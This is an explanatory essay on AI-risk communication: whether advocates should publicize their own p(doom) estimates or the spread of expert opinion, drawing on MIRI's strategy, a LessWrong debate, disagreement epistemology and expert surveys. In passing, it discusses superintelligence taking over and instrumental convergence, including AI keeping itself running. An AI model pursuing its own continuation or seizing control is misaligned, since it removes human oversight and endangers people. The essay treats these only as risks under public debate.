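# Should AI Risk Advocates Publicize Their Own Estimates of Doom or the Range of Expert Views?

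## The choice and the exchange that set it out

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began among programmers and AI researchers on internet forums and reached a wider public in 2023. That year Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom), as Malo Bourgon, who was there, recalled in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. People differ on whether the term covers the next ten years or the whole century, and on whether it includes a catastrophe that leaves a few people alive.

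Anyone who wants to warn the public about AI risk has to decide whether to report their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe or the spread of estimates across a stated group, such as machine learning researchers. The two can differ widely. An advocate may think catastrophe is nearly certain while knowing that other informed people think it unlikely. People who agree that the danger is serious disagree, sometimes sharply, about which the public should hear.

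Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Nobody has built it yet, so many of the warnings give the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it with present methods. The people who give these warnings think present methods fall short on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

### How MIRI came to address the public

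The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds one of the most pessimistic views in the field and states it openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares, now its president, had written that the institute's latest research push had "largely failed".

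Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's staff had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the subject more seriously than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had been the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She wanted research to remain a substantial focus, and thought the field was shorter on technical arguments for government advisers and company decision-makers than on philosophical arguments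 for the public.

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, then communications manager, explained the approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility. She declined, writing that many organisations already took this pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that only the full message would move governments to take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. She accepted that, in the short term, some people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it.

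The first commenter praised the candour but rejected the content. They believed that several people at MIRI put the probability of doom this century above 80% if the world did not agree to a pause, but the commenter's own estimate for that scenario was below 20%. Neither Duleba's post nor Bourgon's gives such a percentage, and both express near-certainty in words, as MIRI usually does.

MIRI's communications team had two members at the start of 2024, according to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Howe joined as a writer in late April, after nineteen years in education, and described the job on 13 December in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024). The post gives the rules the team tries to follow. Its writers speak up even when doing so makes them somewhat less respectable. Howe added that respectability might be overrated, but that credibility was not. The writers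 aim to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. They say only what they believe to be true, label conjecture as conjecture and express their uncertainty. They do not knowingly use weak arguments, and they ask for what they think is necessary, without asking for more to leave room for negotiation.

None of these rules covers other people's estimates. A writer who wants to express uncertainty could describe her own or the field's. The choice makes a large difference to what she writes if her organisation's leaders have little uncertainty themselves.

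### Herd and "yams"

Howe also put the post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, under the title *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, replied with warm praise for the slow pace and the policy of saying what one means. But he thought that overstated certainty was already reducing the movement's credibility, and he asked MIRI to practise epistemic modesty, claiming no more confidence than the evidence and the state of expert opinion allow. "If we build it we all die" seemed to him to exaggerate what people collectively know, and he thought opponents could mock it as foolish or as a deliberate deception. He suggested saying that alignment might be very difficult, and that nobody should build agents smarter than humans without a very sound case that they are safe. Herd had his own developed opinion about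 how hard alignment is, but given the range of expert views, he thought it fairest to say that "we do not yet know".

A MIRI employee who posts as "yams" answered, stressing that the views were personal. Yams first argued that the slogan requires only that the world be on course to build superintelligence before solving alignment, even if alignment is not hard. Yams thought this very likely, given where the money and effort were going. A third participant objected that the slogan is false if alignment turns out to be trivial, and yams amended the comment to admit this. The third participant also doubted the slogan's second half. Even if a superintelligence with alien goals took over completely, this participant thought "we all die" was only 25–50% likely to be a good description of the result, since such a system might keep some humans alive if doing so took few resources.

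Herd was not persuaded that the default was so clear. He expected the companies to become more serious once they had a capable agent in front of them, and he pointed out that the people building these systems publicly disagree with MIRI about whether alignment is on track, as do some outside experts. He named Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, whose essay "AI is easy to control" he strongly disagreed with, and said it would be hard to claim that they are not experts. He saw no need to have that argument, because a 50% chance of everyone dying ought to alarm people enough, and he thought one could convey roughly that chance by saying "some experts think 99%, others think 1%, so we collectively just don't know". (The two percentages were his illustration, not survey results, and 50% is their midpoint.) He added that an advocate who gives a personal estimate instead of the credible range is on average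 less trustworthy as a voice for a broad population, and shows insular thinking. In a later edit he conceded that some people would hear 50% and say "roll the dice", though he expected most to be appalled.

Yams replied that MIRI does not try to speak for a broad population. "MIRI represents MIRI", and is one of many voices from which policymakers form a view. Yams argued that having to represent all scientific opinion would unduly burden MIRI, which has never claimed to do so, and that anyone who wants an organisation devoted to that should help found one. Yams also worried that promising to argue only in line with the consensus could oblige advocates to act against their own beliefs.

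Herd answered that his proposal needed no new body and no extra work. MIRI already knew that experts disagree and would only have to mention it "instead of just giving their own opinion". He thought outsiders were largely right to see MIRI's beliefs as the product of one man, Yudkowsky, and that citing several people would be more credible, however expert Yudkowsky was. In partial concession, yams said that drafts then in production did cite other people, including experts with a lower p(doom). But yams rejected uncertainty as the message, because "We're really not sure" is a bad strategy for people who are sure, as MIRI's leaders famously are.

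Herd replied more sharply that the leaders were just as famously wrong about how sure they should be, and that nobody can rationally be more than 99% confident about such a theoretical question. He had spent at least a hundred hours following Yudkowsky's reasoning, and in his experience Yudkowsky's discussions with other experts always ended in a clash of intuitions. But he cared less about whether the figure was true than about how it sounded. He said that an estimate above 99.9% "sounds crazy" and takes a long, complicated argument to defend, and that because MIRI is so visible, the damage could spread to everyone who urges caution. He also asked what yams had meant by calling the message "bad". If yams meant dishonest, Herd said, "we're really not sure" is perfectly honest when "we" means humanity. If yams meant ineffective, Herd could not believe that the public would let AI development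 go ahead after hearing that experts were utterly split.

(On that last point he has an ally at MIRI. Duncan Sabien, who joined the communications team at the end of 2024, has argued elsewhere that a split among experts is no comfort when the question is one of existential danger. Nuclear physicists, as Sabien observes, do not differ wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, and when AI experts do differ wildly about AI, it shows how loosely everyone understands it.)

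Yams replied, "By bad I mean dishonest", and explained that "we" meant the speaker, in this case MIRI. Yams then repeated the claims that Herd's opening comment had made a straw man of the position that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and that MIRI was poorly suited to be a neutral mouthpiece for scientific consensus. Yams also did not recognise MIRI's strategy in Herd's summary of it, which was that one man and the people he had recruited were sure of failure.

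Herd closed by saying that they were talking past each other. He admitted that he was probably exaggerating MIRI's claims. He had not surveyed its official communications, his impression came mostly from Yudkowsky's posts, and he had not seen Yudkowsky use a figure like 99.9% in some time. But he said he had never suggested that MIRI should claim to represent a scientific consensus, only that it should say "different experts believe a lot of different things". He thought that accurately reporting the range of other people's opinions was just as honest as reporting one's own. He argued that if honesty forbade advocates to play down the least convincing part of their message, they would find it hard to have a communications strategy at all.

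Both complaints have some merit. Early on, Herd objected to MIRI's stating its own opinion "instead of a reasonable statement of the consensus", which reads like a request to replace one with the other. Later he made a much smaller request, that MIRI mention disagreement alongside its opinion. Yams kept answering the larger request, and at one point quoted Herd's remark that "that" would be more effective, but replaced "that" with "claiming to speak for scientific consensus" in brackets. The word "we" caused similar confusion. MIRI's leaders can be nearly sure while humanity as a whole does not know, and an advocate could state both facts together. The two actually disagreed only about whether an advocate who is nearly sure may leave out humanity's uncertainty, and what would be lost by including it.

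MIRI did not soften its message. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost the same sentence Herd had objected to. The book came out nine months after the exchange and was an instant bestseller, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026). In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) repeated that it was not exaggerating for effect, but insisted that people could still prevent the outcome.

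### Four policies, four arguments

An advocate has four options. The first is to give only a personal estimate. On a podcast in October 2026, the host asked Soares whether he saw a better-than-even chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and he replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The book's title also fits this option. It contains no figure, but it expresses its authors' view that death is close to certain if a stated condition is met.

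An advocate can also report only the spread of informed views and withhold a personal estimate, as in Herd's sentence about 99% and 1%. Or the advocate can give both. MIRI partly does this in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that both Howe (as tanagrabeast) and yams worked on. *The Problem* says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years and, on another occasion, put the risk above 50%. Hinton's lower figure shows that a worried scientist can be much less sure than MIRI, but both figures come from one person, so they don't show the spread of informed views.

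The remaining policy is to give no number. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which lists the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People with very different estimates could sign it, and hundreds of scientists and company leaders did.

Four arguments bear on the choice. The argument from honesty is that advocates who are nearly sure of catastrophe mislead their listeners if they report only that experts differ. Soares has since made a version of this argument in an essay on courage. The argument from misrepresentation is that a confident personal estimate gives the public a false picture of what informed people think. The argument about newcomers is that people new to the subject adopt a prominent person's number before they have weighed the reasons for it. Herd and yams hardly discuss this argument,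 but it underlies a worry in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a belief in near-certain death would do harm if it spread through the community. The argument from credibility, which Herd cared about most, is that people dismiss a speaker whose estimate sounds extreme, and may then dismiss moderate researchers and policy work as well.

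## What a personal estimate of doom reports

Herd objected to MIRI's "just giving their own opinion", and yams defended it, but neither asked which opinion that meant. An advocate who has thought hard about AI will usually have several sincere estimates of the probability of catastrophe at once, and the highest may be more than three times the lowest. The estimates differ because they can cover different events, different periods and different assumptions about what people will build, and because she can give them before or after adjusting for other people's disagreement.

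### The event and the deadline

In its narrowest sense, doom means that AI kills everyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he means only this. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the wider notion of existential risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which also covers futures in which people survive but can never escape a drastically worse state.

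The definition of doom can more than double one person's estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. A journalist could truthfully report either number as Christiano's P(doom).

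Someone who hears only a P(doom) number has to guess which event it refers to. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagined an example. Alice announces a P(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control of their future. Bob thinks she means that AI will kill everyone, so he answers that his own figure is about 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. In fact, Bob thinks it 95% likely that they won't, and he finds that acceptable. They agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but Alice believes the opposite.

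Catch-all wording such as "or similarly bad outcomes" does not help much. Sebastian Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from another writer's phrase and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

An estimate's deadline can also change when someone repeats it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Amanda Shendruk (2026) quoted this correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few sentences later restated it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. A reader could as easily extend the period. A steady risk of 10% a decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, although few people expect the risk to be steady, since most warnings tie the danger to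 the arrival of superintelligence.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends defining the event so that anyone can check whether it happened, and setting a date. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems make forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

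Few of the best-known estimates are so exact. In the table, Hubinger's and Amodei's figures come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the rest come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | over 10% | human extinction | next decade |
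| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | about 20% | AI kills Krakovna herself | before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (2011) | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI (2024) | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | "undefined" |

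Hubinger's 10% may well reflect more alarm than Krakovna's 20%, because it covers ten years and hers covers nearly eighty. William Leiss and Richard Smith charted many such estimates to accompany their book on extinction risk. In the chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, they warn that the definitions, periods and conditions vary, and that readers should be cautious about comparing the estimates directly.

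### If someone builds it

Legg's estimate is conditional. It gives the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds human-level AI. Growiec and Prettner write such an estimate as p(doom|TAI), where TAI is transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people. They distinguish it from plain p(doom), which they say typically refers to extinction within this century.

Suppose an advocate is 95% sure that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and thinks it 60% likely that someone will. The chance that both happen is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Her full unconditional estimate has another term:

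P(doom) = (0.95 × 0.60) + (q × 0.40)

Here q is the chance she gives to an AI catastrophe if nobody builds superintelligence in that way. The result is 57% if q is zero and 61% if q is 10%. Neither figure includes disasters in which AI plays no part, though some people count those as doom too. In *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, hadad (2026) argues that stopping AI development would still leave humanity exposed to threats such as engineered organisms.

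Another advocate could also reach 57% by thinking it 95% likely that someone builds superintelligence with present methods and 60% likely that everyone dies if they do. Both advocates would give an interviewer the same number, even though the second is more hopeful about present methods and less hopeful that people will hold back.

The conditional figure also stays the same when politics changes. If governments signed a treaty that cut the chance of anyone building superintelligence with present methods to 10%, the original advocate's unconditional estimate would fall to 9.5% (again with q at zero), but she would still be 95% sure that everyone would die if someone built it that way. The conditional figure is therefore the natural one for people who want such a treaty.

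In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single unconditional P(doom) "defeatist" and prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. One person may have a high P(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that if most pessimists think the world can prevent catastrophe, but everyone assumes they think it can't, the pessimists' estimates could help cause an avoidable disaster.

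A speaker can also make one conditional claim depend on another. According to Axios, Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people "could die" if that happened. He expected the loss of control under that condition but called mass death only a possibility. Reporting this as a prediction of extinction would drop the condition and replace loss of control with extinction as the event he expected.

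### Before and after counting other people's opinions

In 2024, Hinton put the risk above 50% but added that he does not usually give that number, because other people think the risk is lower. He said a figure reflecting the opinions of everybody he knew would be about 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the "more than 50 percent", as his personal estimate. The Conversation gives only a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Both are accurate, but someone who read only one would miss that Hinton holds both views and has explained how they fit together.

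Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have names for the two kinds of figure. Hinton's independent impression is the estimate he reaches from the arguments and evidence alone, and his all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to other people's views. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the movement's main forum, the idea seems to have begun with a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others".

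In a 2021 forum post, Michael Aird distinguished independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold their views. Aird's own impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought a lot about existential risk seemed to agree, so his all-things-considered belief was closer to theirs, and he let that belief guide his research and career. He still thought people should feel comfortable reporting an impression that differs from the experts' views, as long as they make clear that it is an independent impression. Otherwise, he worried, a community's beliefs could become too certain and too similar.

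The advocate with the 57% can make the same adjustment. Say her peers' estimates of the same event average 16%, and she gives 30% weight to her own model and 70% to theirs. Her all-things-considered estimate is then (0.30 × 57) + (0.70 × 16), or about 28%. She can truthfully give 95%, 57% or 28% as her own figure.

### How far disagreement should move her

The 28% depends on the weights, and philosophers disagree about how to set them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the topic "a mere infant", because philosophers as a group began to study it rigorously only this century. Most of the debate concerns epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question.

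*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as her own. Elga imagines two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races. They watch a race, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many races she could become extremely confident that she was the better judge, without ever learning a result. Elga finds this absurd, because comparing verdicts gives no evidence about who made the mistakes. So each friend should think the other equally likely to be right.

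On the equal weight view, the more peers an advocate has, the less her own assessment should count. Elga accepts that if the advocate has 99 peers and all have judged independently, her assessment should count for only a hundredth of the total. If her peers average 16%, her final estimate would then be just above 16%. She gives her own model 30% of the weight, which is more than an equal share once she has three peers, so on this view she needs a reason to trust herself more than them.

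David Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, traces the quarrel among philosophers to a single principle, roughly that a person must judge how reliable dissenters are without relying on the reasoning in dispute. This means she cannot dismiss them as bad judges just because she thinks they are wrong about the disputed question. But Elga thinks people in real controversies often have other grounds for discounting dissenters. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and they have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions. She therefore does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view does not require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

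A confident pessimist about AI can reason like Ann. She may think the optimists are wrong about whether training gives AI systems goals of their own and about how quickly AI will improve, and so decline to count them as peers about doom. The optimists can do the same to her. Elga says that when Ann and Beth disagree across a whole outlook, setting aside everything they dispute leaves Ann with no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view then gives no definite answer. That falls short of showing that Ann, or the pessimist, is right to be confident. Elga thinks people who share most of an outlook and differ on a few points must give each other significant weight. If he is right, a MIRI researcher should be moved most by people who share most of MIRI's worries but still put the chance of doom at 10% or 20%.

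She might also say that the optimists' numbers are absurd. Elga discusses an example of Christensen's in which two friends calculate their shares of a modest dinner bill, and one gets $28 and the other $280. The friend who got $28 can reasonably trust that answer, because anyone would expect in advance that an insane-looking answer is probably wrong. This advantage can disappear if the other friend finds $28 just as insane. Given Herd's reaction to near-certainty, MIRI cannot assume that only its opponents' numbers look absurd.

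Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view ignores too much. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. If it supports 0.2, Kelly sees no reason why the person who read it correctly should move as far as the one who misread it. He also imagines two peers who badly misjudge evidence that supports only 0.3, one giving 0.7 and the other 0.9. On the equal weight view, it would then be reasonable for both to believe 0.8. Kelly doubts that rational belief can be reached so easily. On his total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and how peers have responded to it.

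Kelly does not let a minority ignore everyone else just because it believes it has read the evidence correctly. He describes a mathematician who has a valid proof of an old conjecture and shows it to colleagues, each of whom independently judges it unsound. They are all mistaken, but Kelly still thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because even someone who has reasoned perfectly cannot be certain of having done so. He adds that peer opinion counts for more as the number of peers grows, until it almost swamps the original evidence. Nobody has anything like a proof that superintelligence would kill everyone, and many informed people have considered the question, so Kelly's view probably also implies that an advocate who is nearly certain of doom should move a long way towards their opinions. How far depends partly on whether they reached those opinions independently.

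Neither view is settled. Stewart Cohen answers Kelly in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*. Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, which is awkward for its defenders because many of their peers reject it. Elga also warns that his view does not in general amount to averaging probabilities, and Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, discuss how hard it is to state the view precisely. In the example, suppose each peer reached 16% by multiplying a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence with present methods by a 40% chance that everyone then dies. If the advocate averages those two parts separately, with the same weights as before, she gets 46% and 56.5%. Their product is 26%, not the 28% she got by averaging the overall estimates.

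Disagreement can also prompt people to investigate a question, not just adjust their estimates. Gowers knew that many very intelligent people were more worried about AI than he was, and that he had thought much less about AI than about climate change, so he decided to read the arguments.

### What the adjusted figure hides

The advocate's 28% already reflects the spread of views, since it is based mostly on other people's estimates, but a listener can't recover those estimates from it. Someone whose own model gave 28%, and whose peers all agreed, would report the same number.

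All-things-considered estimates also understate how much people disagree. An optimist whose own model gives 2%, and who uses the same weights and the same peer average of 16%, will report about 12%. The two models differ by 55 points, but the published estimates differ by only about 16. Anyone who then averages such estimates will count some people's opinions several times.

An advocate asked to "state your own estimate" therefore has three figures to choose from. The 95% is her estimate of doom if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, while the 57% also depends on what she thinks governments and companies will do. Only the 28% allows for the disagreement that Herd wanted MIRI to mention, and someone who hears that figure alone will not learn that the disagreement exists.

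## What the field's spread of views is

Herd wanted MIRI to tell people that experts disagree. An advocate who does so must choose which experts to count, and that choice changes the figures a lot. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among people with excellent general forecasting records was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a 2026 survey of people prominent in work on existential risk, the median chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The groups answered different questions, which explains some of the gap, but the groups themselves are also very different.

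### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Several of the newest surveys of AI researchers do not measure P(doom), though a campaigner could easily quote them as if they did. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy, which might be held by someone who thinks catastrophe is 2% likely or someone who worries only about jobs.

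A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes, "Our survey suggests not". O'Donovan (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, concludes that researchers and policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. But people asked for their greatest worry tend to name something likely or already happening, so a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still answer "misinformation".

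Other surveys do ask for probabilities, but of much milder events. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An advocate who said "experts see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe" would be quoting the survey correctly, but few listeners would guess that a large enough financial loss counts.

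The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closer to measuring P(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, launched it in June 2025 and regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly from tournaments about geopolitics. The experts take some care over their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

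LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, included a question about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median forecasts when no scenario was specified.

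| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An advocate who expects rapid progress could fairly quote the 10%, as long as she states the condition. This matters because forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had also underestimated it. If the panel has made the same mistake, its unconditional estimate is probably too low by its own reasoning. But even experts told to assume rapid progress remain far from MIRI's near-certainty. Some of them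 expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before the death toll reached 10%.

None of these figures exactly measures P(doom), because they count disasters that nine in ten people survive and leave out a future in which hardly anyone dies but humanity permanently loses control.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to a much smaller event that LEAP also covered, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70% and the median expert 62%. A person can expect serious harm from AI and still think it very unlikely to kill hundreds of millions.

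The AI models whose forecasts Harford reported are more pessimistic than LEAP's human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models and uses almost the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Harford gave a figure under 5% for 2050, but he may have used forecasts from a different date, since the models make new ones every week.

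It is unclear how much these forecasts add. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. Whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen decades from now is far from a traditional question. The four models are also not independent of one another, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them learned from text that includes the human argument about doom.

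In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, and quoting only one would leave out part of their view.

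The answers also varied with respondents' jobs. When asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of "overstated". But only about 9% of respondents, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. If the sample had been half safety researchers and half academics, with the same average answers in each group, the overall average would have been 2.42, on the other side of neutral.

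Field also found that many experts did not know the safety literature. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field infers that safety advocates should explain the basics better. That may be right, but their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it.

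### The older surveys that people still quote

The estimate of AI doom most often attributed to AI researchers is 5%. It comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked a subset how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 1,321 answered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

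For another question in the series, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms human workers at every task, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* records. In 2022 the median for the worst outcome was 5%. The question has no deadline, and the worst outcome includes anything a respondent thinks is about as bad as extinction. Journalists nevertheless reported the 2023 results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised both that headline and the survey, suggesting that the survey might lean towards alarm. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing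 that people underrate it because of misunderstandings.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Many researchers were both optimistic and worried. Some 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of everyone who answered, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

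The most careful comparison of different kinds of expert is still the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They read background material, including any earlier estimates, and debated one another before giving their final forecasts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put them at 12% and 3%.

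Estimates also varied more within each group than between the groups. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Much of that ratio comes from people choosing between one in a million and something far smaller, a choice few of them could defend with evidence. Even so, the superforecasters' 0.4% figure is the midpoint of widely differing estimates rather than a shared opinion.

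In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12%. In 2026, LEAP's experts put it at 5% for the same death toll and deadline. The two panels contain different people, so the difference may only reflect who took part, rather than experts becoming less worried.

### Who counts as the field

The table lists the main estimates for the end of the century, along with the 2023 researcher survey, whose question on this did not specify a time frame.

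| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace (2023) | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| LEAP's experts (2026) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO's AI models (2026) | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
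| Leading people in existential risk (2026) | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

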